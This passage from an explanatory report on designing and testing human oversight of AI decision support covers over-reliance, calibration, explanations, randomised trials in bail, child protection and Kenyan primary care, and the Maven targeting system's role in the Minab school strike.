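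Forcing also takes time and tends to reduce goodwill towards the system. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a day of 100 cases. Participants tended to like and trust the system less when they did well on the meals it got wrong, so an organisation that relies on a satisfaction survey could remove a design that was working.

Later results are less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who formed their own view first did no better once the AI had failed. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing may even worsen automation bias in some settings.

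Forcing seems safest when accepting wrong advice would do serious harm and the person can judge the case well unaided. If she can't, making her think longer may only make her more committed to a bad first answer. When a second person is available, the tie-break design avoids this problem because neither person sees the advice.

### One answer, several options or only the evidence

A single answer is quick to accept, whether it is right or wrong. A list lets the person compare options, but its effect depends on whether she may choose something that isn't on it.

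Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a system that limits the actions people can choose from in a game. It improved their play, although the AI largely outperformed people who played without support. People don't have to work out when to trust the AI, because the list keeps their choices close to good options. This reduces under-reliance by design. But if the list contains the right answer in 95% of cases, nobody who has to choose from it can be right more than 95% of the time. Having to choose from the list also takes away some of a person's authority to decide. A doctor should be able to prescribe a drug that the software left out, so her list should remain a suggestion.

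The system can also describe the case instead of recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the biased AI gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased.

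Flags may also weaken the influence of good advice, so they are much better suited to cases where people already judge well and the AI might be biased than to cases where people judge badly.

Showing only the evidence can increase over-reliance if the evidence favours one option. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an early version of the study by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, describes an exercise-planning experiment in which some participants saw a remark such as "pilates supports flexibility goals" without a recommendation. They over-relied on the AI more than participants who saw a recommendation with an explanation. A larger follow-up found the same, but only among people who scored low on need for cognition. Participants chose between just two exercise plans, so a remark in favour of one was close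 to a recommendation. They may have accepted it more readily because they felt they had reached the conclusion themselves.

The remedy would be to show the case for and against each option. The summary in the GPT-4 trial showed both for every diagnosis, and the physicians in that trial improved. Physicians in an earlier study, who used ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases, did not improve significantly. However, physicians were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, and 32% of those in the earlier study had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in the later one. The summary may have helped, but experience with AI could explain part of the difference.

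### Confidence figures and calibration

A confidence figure is meant to help the person decide when to follow the AI and when to look harder. It can do so only if it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% turn out to be right.

Suppose a radiologist knows roughly how accurate she is on each type of scan. She uses the AI's answer when its confidence is higher than her own chance of being right, and otherwise keeps her own.

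| | 100 scans of type A | 100 scans of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the AI displays | 90% | 60% |
| Scans the AI gets right | 70 | 85 |
| Scans she gets right alone | 80 | 75 |
| Whose answer she uses | The AI's | Her own |
| Right answers | 70 | 75 |

She finishes with 145 right answers. She would have had 155 without the AI, and the AI alone would also have had 155. The misleading display makes the pair do worse than either would alone, even though she follows a sensible rule. The inflated figure makes her over-rely on the AI for type A, and the low figure makes her under-rely on it for type B. If the display had shown 70% and 85%, the same rule would have given her 165 right answers.

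Comparing averages would hide this fault, because the AI's average displayed confidence of 75% is close to the 77.5% of scans it gets right. A hospital should group past cases by the confidence displayed, and separately by type of patient or image, and count how often the AI was right in each group. Each group needs a fair number of cases, because even if the AI is well calibrated, the number right in a group of 100 cases marked 80% could easily fall between 72 and 88.

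Calibration isn't sufficient either, because a useful figure also has to vary with the AI's chance of being right. If the software displayed 77.5% on every scan, it would be calibrated across the 200, but the figure wouldn't help tell one scan from another.

People may also misread a number that isn't a probability. The face-matching software in Kokje and colleagues' study could display a similarity score, and any pair scoring above 60% counted as a match. A score of 65% meant that the software had decided on a match, not that there was a 65% chance of one. Seeing the score didn't improve participants' accuracy, even though they had received an explanation of it. When they had to ask for the score, they usually did so because they doubted the advice, and they then followed it less, even when it was right. In the meal experiment, a message about the AI's confidence on uncertain cases also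 made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

A confidence figure by itself seems to do little, and the coloured lights in the trial with planted errors may have worked because of the other models behind them. An organisation that can't verify its AI's confidence figures should leave them out, because a wrong figure of 90% can do more damage than no figure.

### Explanations can persuade without informing

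Explanations, which designers often hope will help people spot bad advice, can make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain.

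One reason may be that an explanation looks like evidence of competence. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. An explanation can also be true and still support the wrong answer. In the exercise experiments, the AI might recommend running to someone who wanted to become more flexible, and explain that running would let them train at the highest intensity they could manage. Anyone who checked only whether the explanation was true would have accepted a bad plan.

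The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. This seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, but both findings can hold, because persuasion alone raises accuracy when the AI is right in most disagreements. In the 1,000-case example, an explanation might raise the share of disagreements in which the radiologist switches to the AI's answer from 34% to 54% when the AI is right, and from 20% to 40% when it is wrong. Both rates rise by 20 points, so she is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

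| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she corrects | 68 | 108 |
| Right answers she abandons | 20 | 40 |
| Total right answers | 748 | 768 |
| Gain over working alone | 48 | 68 |

The explanation increases her gain but also doubles the number of right answers she gives up. If she had been right in most disagreements, the same explanation would have lowered her score. Explanations also may not have caused the larger gains in the meta-analysis, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in their tasks or their AI.

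Explanations should help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones when they make the answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations sometimes help, and easier checking is a likely reason. The reviewer whose checks took two minutes each spent 200 minutes for every error she found. If the explanation pointed her to the exact line in the file and cut each check to 12 seconds, she would spend 20 minutes per error.

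An insurer's AI might justify refusing a claim by quoting the clause that excludes flood damage and linking to the photograph that shows the flood. A handler can check both in seconds. A chart showing that "claim history" contributed 31% to the decision gives her nothing to check. In the GPT-4 trial, one physician noticed that the AI had wrongly said the patient had a fever. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the 100.4°F threshold. The mistake was easy to catch because the physician could check the AI's statement against the case notes.

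An organisation can test its own explanations by copying the design of *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. This experiment randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups for a series of radiology cases. One group had no AI, and the others saw either the AI's standard answer, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or its reasoning step by step. Comparing the standard-answer group with the group without AI measures the effect of the advice, and comparing it with the other two measures what each kind of explanation adds. Without the standard-answer group, the organisation would attribute the benefit of the advice to the explanation. It should also report cases with right and wrong advice separately, since an explanation that merely persuades will raise accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong.

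### Help that adapts to the person and the case

If each kind of help suits some cases and people better than others, software could choose which kind to offer. Buçinca and colleagues built such a system at Harvard using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions bring the highest reward.

For each question, the system could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request them. It chose on the basis of five things: the person's need for cognition, her knowledge at the start, her record so far on the kind of question, the kind of question itself, and whether the AI was right. The reward was

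(1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without AI.

The system optimized only for correct answers on the current question when λ was 0, and only for teaching when λ was 1. The researchers trained it on the records of 142 people who had received varying kinds of help, then tested it on new participants.

In both tests, with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercise plans for fictitious patients. Those given help aimed at accuracy scored significantly higher than those who always got a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups also showed synergy. In the first test, participants high in need for cognition scored 75% with the system, compared with 59% alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, those low in need for cognition scored 77% with the system, compared with 73% for the AI. Help aimed at learning worked less reliably. It improved later unaided answers only in the first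 test, and only for people low in need for cognition.

These results depend on a large advantage that no real system would have. In the experiments, the researchers told the system whether the AI's recommendation was right, a simplification they acknowledge is not realistic. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, instead describes the system as taking into account how confident the AI is. With the information it was given, the system could show right recommendations and withhold wrong ones. A person from the first test who accepted every right recommendation and answered the other questions alone would have scored about 88%, so even a score of 75% leaves much of the advantage unused.

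A working version would need to estimate when the AI is wrong, and its value would depend on how well calibrated that estimate was. The system would show bad advice with full emphasis if the AI were confidently wrong, and would hide good advice and cause under-use if the AI were unsure of advice that was right.

The experiments still show that one fixed display probably isn't best for everybody. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support suits her. It could suit a team with varied experience if the organisation learns the right answers soon enough to train it. It would work badly for child protection, where the organisation may never learn the correct answer. An organisation that uses a tool like this should record what each person saw, or it won't be able to explain later why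 two colleagues treated similar cases differently.

### Defaults and unequal effort

The design of the form that displays a recommendation can influence the decision as much as the recommendation's wording. If the software fills in the suggested category in advance, a radiologist accepts it just by signing, whereas an empty field requires her to choose. Filling in the field will probably make radiologists more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and it prevents the hospital from recording their own first answers.

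Many organisations ask for written reasons only when someone rejects the advice. The purpose is often sensible, since a record of overrides can reveal faults in the AI. But it also makes agreement the easier choice. Suppose a claims handler thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability *p* and there are only two possible answers. Let *V* be what a right answer is worth to her, measured in minutes of effort, and *c* the minutes it takes to write the reasons. Rejecting is worth *pV* − *c* to her and accepting is worth (1 − *p*)*V*, so she rejects only when

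p > ½ + c / 2V.

Without the form, she would reject any recommendation she thought more than 50% likely to be wrong. If giving reasons takes two minutes and a right answer is worth ten minutes to her, that threshold rises to 60%, so she will accept some recommendations she believes are probably wrong. On a busy day, when she has less time to spare, the threshold rises further.

Real people don't calculate like this, and extra effort doesn't always stop them from overriding a recommendation. The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Still, we can expect the extra effort to increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance.

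That may be what an organisation wants if its overrides mostly do harm, as most of the bail judges' did. If it keeps people in charge to catch errors, it should make switching to the AI's answer take as much effort as overriding it. One way is to ask for a short reason whenever a handler's first answer differs from the AI's, whichever answer she finally chooses. Handlers who agreed with the AI from the start don't have to write anything. The reasons for switching also show whether people found new evidence or simply deferred.

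### The choices side by side

The effects below are the most likely ones, but several rest on a single experiment or on reasoning alone. An organisation should check them by comparing its own switching and keeping rates before and after a change.

| Choice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance or under-use | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | Tends to rise | Tends to fall | The AI is clearly better than the person |
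| Advice on request | Falls when people don't ask, but not when they do | Under-use rises | People know when they need help |
| Advice only after a disagreement | Unclear | Fell in the face-matching experiment | The organisation wants a record of first answers |
| Cognitive forcing | Fell in the meal experiment, but not reliably since | Probably rises | Wrong acceptances are costly and people judge well alone |
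| A limited list of options | People can't escape a list without the right answer | Falls | The list almost always contains the right answer |
| A neutral description without a recommendation | Falls | May rise | People judge well and the AI may be biased |
| One-sided evidence without a recommendation | Can rise | Unclear | Few cases |
| Calibrated confidence that varies by case | Should fall | Should fall | The organisation can verify the figures |
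| An explanation that is hard to check | Rises | Falls | Few cases |
| An explanation that makes checking cheap | Should fall | Should fall | The file contains the facts needed to check |
| Adaptive help | Falls if the system can tell when the AI is wrong | Rises if it hides good advice | Correct answers arrive quickly |
| Suggested answer filled in, or reasons required only for rejection | Rises | Falls | Most overrides do harm |

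## Testing the arrangement in real operations

Organisations often judge an AI by its accuracy on a test set of past cases with known answers. That accuracy doesn't predict the quality of the final decisions, because a good recommendation can lose its value at several points before anybody benefits from it.

Suppose that, judging by a test set, an AI could correct 100 staff mistakes in every 1,000 cases. Live cases differ from the test cases, so it spots only 80. Staff consult it in 70% of cases, which leaves 56, and accept half of its corrections, which leaves 28. If one corrected decision in ten changes what happens to the person concerned, about three people in 1,000 are better off, and wrong recommendations will have harmed some others. The numbers are invented, but real arrangements have lost much of their expected benefit at each of these steps.

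An organisation can test the steps in order, starting with the safest.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Running silently beside current practice | How accurate the AI and the staff each are on live cases | What people do with the advice |
| Simulated cases with planted errors | Which wrong recommendations people catch | How they behave with a real queue and real consequences |
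| A randomised trial in live work | Whether decisions and outcomes improve | How often people catch rare errors |
| Monitoring afterwards | Whether accuracy, use or reliance has changed | Whether the AI still helps, unless some cases go without it |

### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the AI processes live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes how this exposed a faulty model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney swollen by a blockage, in infants. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.90 at first but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The developers found that the new cases differed from the earlier ones in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After they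 corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

Without the silent stage, doctors would have received worthless advice. If they had sensibly ignored it, patients' results might never have revealed the fault.

A British team used the same approach for chest X-rays, as *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains. Radiologists couldn't see the AI's output, so it couldn't bias them or delay anyone's care. The team used the findings to choose the software's settings. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends also testing the AI at this stage on deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal.

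A silent trial measures how the person and the AI each perform alone on the same live cases, which gives an organisation two of the three results it needs. It also collects the AI's real mistakes for later use. But if the AI flags a patient whom the doctor has sent home, nobody learns which was right unless someone examines the patient again. The hospital should have specialists review a sample of disagreements soon enough to call back anyone who needs treatment.

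*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites research that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and wide variation in how people run and report them. A buyer who hears that a product has passed a silent trial should ask how many cases and which sites the trial covered, and who checked the answers.

### Simulated cases with planted errors

The next stage is to give staff prepared cases in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong. The organisation knows every right answer, so it can measure the switching and keeping rates from far fewer cases than live work would require. It can also test how staff respond to mistakes that are too dangerous to wait for, such as a missed cancer.

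Simulations are less realistic than live work because participants know that no patient will be harmed. In the trials of ChatGPT's diagnostic advice, errors also affected three of the six cases, far more than anyone would tolerate in a clinic. Researchers who need a large sample may have to recruit from outside the profession. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment in which more than 600 people, after brief training, looked for cancer in specially designed mammograms with a computer's prompts. Such a study can compare two displays, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many cancers its radiologists would miss. Simulation is better for rejecting bad designs and finding errors that staff can't see than for forecasting live performance.

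### What to randomise and whom to count

A randomised trial assigns access to the AI by chance, so later differences between the groups come from the AI or from luck. The organisation can randomise cases, decision-makers or whole sites. The choice matters because people learn and talk to each other, which can spread the AI's effects to the group meant to work without it.

Randomising by case usually requires the fewest cases, because each decision-maker works both with and without advice, so differences in skill cancel out. The weakness is that decision-makers may carry habits learned from the advice into cases without it. A judge who notices that the algorithm gives little weight to an old conviction, for example, may start to do the same for defendants without a score. Both sets of decisions might then improve, and the trial would show no effect.

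Randomising decision-makers avoids this problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers (Kenyan practitioners with a three-year diploma) to have the AI either always or never. But the officers shared 16 clinics and could discuss cases. The researchers excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave the AI to some officers who shouldn't have had it. Randomising whole sites, as the British stethoscope trial did, puts colleagues at each site in the same group but leaves fewer units to compare.

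Leaks between groups can exaggerate the AI's benefit as well as hide it. If cases with AI advice take up more of the staff's time, the other cases get less attention, and the AI looks better than it is.

Larger units also make each case less informative, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A trial has to increase its sample by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

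Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only 0.006. Even with so little similarity, 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 randomised individually.

When the same people return during a trial, they have to stay in the same group. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in child protection and randomised by household, so that a family reported three times stayed in one group. An earlier trial had randomised by team and day, so families reported repeatedly could move between groups, and many would eventually have had a decision made with the score.

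Not everyone with access to a tool uses it. Comparing users with non-users would repeat the problem in the stethoscope trial, where doctors chose which patients to examine. Analysts therefore count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, a rule called *intention to treat*. The result shows the effect of providing the tool, which is what the organisation has to decide whether to do.

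Analysts can then estimate the effect in cases where people used the tool by dividing the overall effect by the share of cases with use. In the child-protection trial, workers consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, and access reduced a measure of harm by 0.05 standard deviations. Dividing 0.05 by 0.73 gives an estimated reduction of about 0.07 standard deviations where workers consulted the score. This assumes that access made no difference when they didn't look at it.

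### When the decision hides the outcome

A jailed defendant can't fail to appear in court, so Angelova and colleagues had to use the court's rota to judge whether detention was right. Researchers call this difficulty the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes they can see. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) instead got round it with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

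The judge there chose between a signature bond, which releases a defendant without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation, which the judge received in a random half of hearings. Some people pay cash bail and go home, so it doesn't always mean detention. No one can observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

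An invented example shows how randomisation helps. Each group has 1,000 defendants, and the only outcome is whether they come to court.

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 200 | 170 | −30 |
| Signature bond, came to court | 550 | 530 | −20 |
| Cash bail, would have come on a signature bond | Unknown | Unknown | +20 |
| Cash bail, would have missed court on a signature bond | Unknown | Unknown | +30 |

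Random assignment gives each group about the same number of people who would come to court on a signature bond. If 20 fewer of these people received one in the group with advice, the judge must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on 20 more. Advice therefore prevented 30 wrong releases and added 20 unnecessary bails, a net improvement of 10 decisions. Nobody knows the total number of unnecessary bails in either group.

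The method requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told a defendant his score and the defendant changed his behavior as a result. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues add that an ordinary A/B test measures effects on decisions and on outcomes separately, so it can't directly show whether the decisions were right.

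The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. When the algorithm and the judge both chose cash bail, they were right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When only the algorithm chose cash bail, the judge had released the defendant, whose behaviour was on record. The missing outcomes are those of people whom the algorithm would have released and the judge did not, 89 of the 943 cases without advice. The researchers can find the range of possible results for the algorithm by assuming first that all of these people would have behaved well, and then that none would. The cases with advice narrow that range.

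Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases given cash bail | 25% | 26% | 36% |
| Decisions that match the algorithm's | 70% | 76% | 100% |
| Errors, compared with the judge alone | – | No significant difference | More unnecessary cash bail, and more errors overall in predicting violent crime |

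The advice made the judge agree with the algorithm slightly more often but did not improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it was harsher. Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, found that an algorithm would have outperformed about 90% of judges. The results may differ because their algorithm released the same share of defendants as each judge, while the Wisconsin algorithm kept its own, stricter threshold. A different threshold might have removed some of the Wisconsin algorithm's errors. The Wisconsin study also covers only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

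The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide from the same facts, and it too imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Current models are far more capable, but they would still lack whatever the judge learned at the hearing.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, confirms that the scores changed decisions without affecting outcomes. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Among all defendants, 28% of the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the group without.

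Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons: the scores separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly, and bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even perfect advice could have prevented few crimes or missed hearings. An organisation should make such an estimate before it pays for a trial. *AI as an intervention* similarly recommends that developers start from the outcome they want to improve and work backwards to what the AI should predict.

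### Child protection: an outcome recorded for every child

Grimon and Mills instead dealt with missing outcomes by using hospital records from across Colorado, which cover children whether or not social workers investigated their families.

In one county, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. No rule tied the score to a decision, so it wasn't a recommendation in the strict sense. The score summarised the family's history and did not include the new allegation. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children.

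Access to the score reduced an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, but this result was not quite significant (p = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high harm, the worst 1% on the index, fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or roughly 20 children. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them, and they hadn't planned the analysis of the worst 1%. The results are encouraging but should be tested in a second trial.

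Workers investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. An evaluation that measured only agreement with the score would have shown no effect. Yet investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% otherwise. Grimon and Mills suggest that having a summary of the family's past let workers concentrate on the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, which is consistent with this explanation.

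Two checks support the main result. When a technical fault hid the score from teams that should have seen it, children did about as well as those in the comparison group. The researchers also found no sign that children without a score did worse on days when many others had one, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule this out.

The law requires an investigation for some allegations, so the trial couldn't let the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the highest-scoring 30%, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The claim that people and the algorithm together do better than either alone is therefore well supported only for the comparison with people alone.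 Workers would also find it harder to outperform an AI that could read the new allegation.

The effects on different groups are harder to establish. Without the score, workers investigated low-risk Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-risk children, but with it the rates were similar. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some subgroups had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink by at least half, but these changes could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a fault in how the statistical software combined the estimates.

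### Primary care: better decisions, similar outcomes

The Kenyan trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read what the clinical officer typed into the patient's record and responded with suggestions and a green, yellow or red signal. Officers could ignore both.

An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had raised expectations. A team from the clinic network and OpenAI examined 39,849 visits and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. The new trial tested whether patients also did better.

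| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, although the unadjusted failure rate was higher with it. The adjustment matters because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI and 9% of those without. Neither difference in failures was statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

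The decisions seem to have improved. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the AI reviewed 2,000 records and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the AI. But officers could copy the AI's text into the record, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect better writing rather than better care.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The physicians considered the officers' choice justified in only 284 cases, which suggests that officers left much sound advice unused.

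Better decisions may also make little difference to common illnesses. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of these conditions get better by themselves. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4o, but they won't remove either limit.

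### Monitoring and the problem of rare errors

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations about who should be responsible for monitoring after launch and when to retire a model, but little direct evidence on how organisations handle either in practice.

Where this is acceptable, an organisation can keep withholding the advice in a small random share of cases to tell whether the AI still helps or whether results have changed for another reason. Dane County gave up this comparison. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 2020 the county would provide the algorithm's assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. The final report on the trial came four years later. Organisations would do better to agree before a trial starts what result would justify expanding, changing or stopping the arrangement.

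Routine monitoring still can't easily show how often people catch the AI's mistakes if it makes few of them. An AI that is wrong in 2% of cases makes about 20 errors in 1,000. If staff catch 10 of the 20, the measured catch rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.22, or 22 percentage points either way.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of errors.

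| Errors observed | Cases needed at a 2% error rate | Margin around a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 22 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10 points |
| 385 | 19,250 | 5 points |

Somebody also has to establish the right answer in all 19,250 cases to find out which recommendations were wrong, which takes about 3,200 hours at ten minutes per case. If some reviewers are much better than others, the sample has to be larger, for the same reason as in the Kenyan trial. A more accurate AI makes measurement harder, because at an error rate of 0.5% the organisation would need 77,000 cases.

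### Planting errors in live work

Planting errors in the live queue, as Neely suggests, avoids most of this checking because the organisation already knows which recommendations are wrong. The software should reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, before the decision takes effect. Mistakes the AI made during the silent trial are good ones to plant, since reviewers may notice invented ones more easily.

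Planting errors at the natural rate reduces expert checking but doesn't save reviewers' time. If 2% of recommendations contain a planted error, reviewers must still go through 19,250 cases to encounter 385. At 10% they need only 3,850 cases, but they see wrong recommendations far more often than usual and may become more watchful. If so, the measured catch rate would be higher than their catch rate in ordinary work.

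Expecting a test may have the same effect. Staff will soon discover that some errors are planted, and hiding the practice could damage their trust. There is little direct evidence on whether people behave normally in live work when they expect planted errors, so an organisation should test this itself. It could tell a random half of its reviewers that their queue will contain planted errors next month, then compare how the two halves handle ordinary cases. If the informed reviewers take longer, open more of the evidence or override more often, their catch rate is probably an upper limit on the rate in normal work. The warning may then also be an inexpensive way to keep people alert, provided they don't start rejecting good advice.

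### The minimum set of figures

A report on a live test should let its readers reach a different conclusion if they value the errors differently. It needs at least these figures:

- *Results for the person alone, the AI alone and both together*, by assigned group and with margins of error. If the AI alone is an estimate, the report should give the best and worst cases.
- *Use and reliance.* These are the share of qualifying cases in which people consulted the AI, the switching and keeping rates, and the number of wrong recommendations behind any catch rate.
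- *Outcomes for the people affected*, with the number missing and the reason.
- *Each kind of error separately, and the cost ratio at which the conclusion changes.* In the invented bail example, advice prevented 30 wrong releases and added 20 unnecessary bails. It is worthwhile if an unnecessary bail does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a missed court date. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues preferred the judge to the algorithm if an unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. At lower ratios the data couldn't settle the question.
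- *Effects by group of people affected*, with the size of each group. In the first analysis of the bail trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), there were signs that the advice made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.
- *The version of the AI and the dates of the test*, because an update can make the results obsolete.
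- *Time per case*, including time spent on cases where the advice changed nothing. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial took 11 minutes in both groups, but consultations with the AI tended to run slightly longer. One extra minute for each of 30 patients would take half an hour from a clinician's day.

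## Making sure the person can really decide

A live test can show that reviewers accept wrong recommendations without showing whether they could have rejected them. To reject one, a reviewer needs time to examine the case, information that doesn't come from the AI, enough skill to judge it, and the freedom to disagree. If she lacks any of these, she has little real authority over the decision, even though it is formally hers. More of one can't make up for the lack of another. For example, a claims handler who sees only the AI's summary of a claim gains very little from ten more minutes to read it.

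### Time

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that US forces use to combine intelligence and propose targets. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that US and Israeli forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. After a month, the total was 13,000.

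That doesn't mean each target got 86 seconds of attention, because several people can work at once:

time per target = 86 seconds × people reviewing at once ÷ reviews per target.

If each target were reviewed once, ten people would have about 14 minutes per target and 50 people would have 72 minutes. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so outsiders can't calculate the actual time per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war.

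In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an American army corps using Maven had roughly matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. If 20 people in two shifts handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get 14 minutes of one person's time, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people did the work. Much of the work saved was surely clerical, but some of it also gave somebody a chance to notice that a target was wrong.

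### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an airstrike hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School in the Iranian town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported that two US cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

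Most of the detail about the AI comes from a Bloomberg investigation, as reported by EconoTimes. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack. The same people said some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars, and the specialists who assess harm to civilians never looked at the site. According to O'Connor, other press reports that also cite US officials mention ignored warnings.

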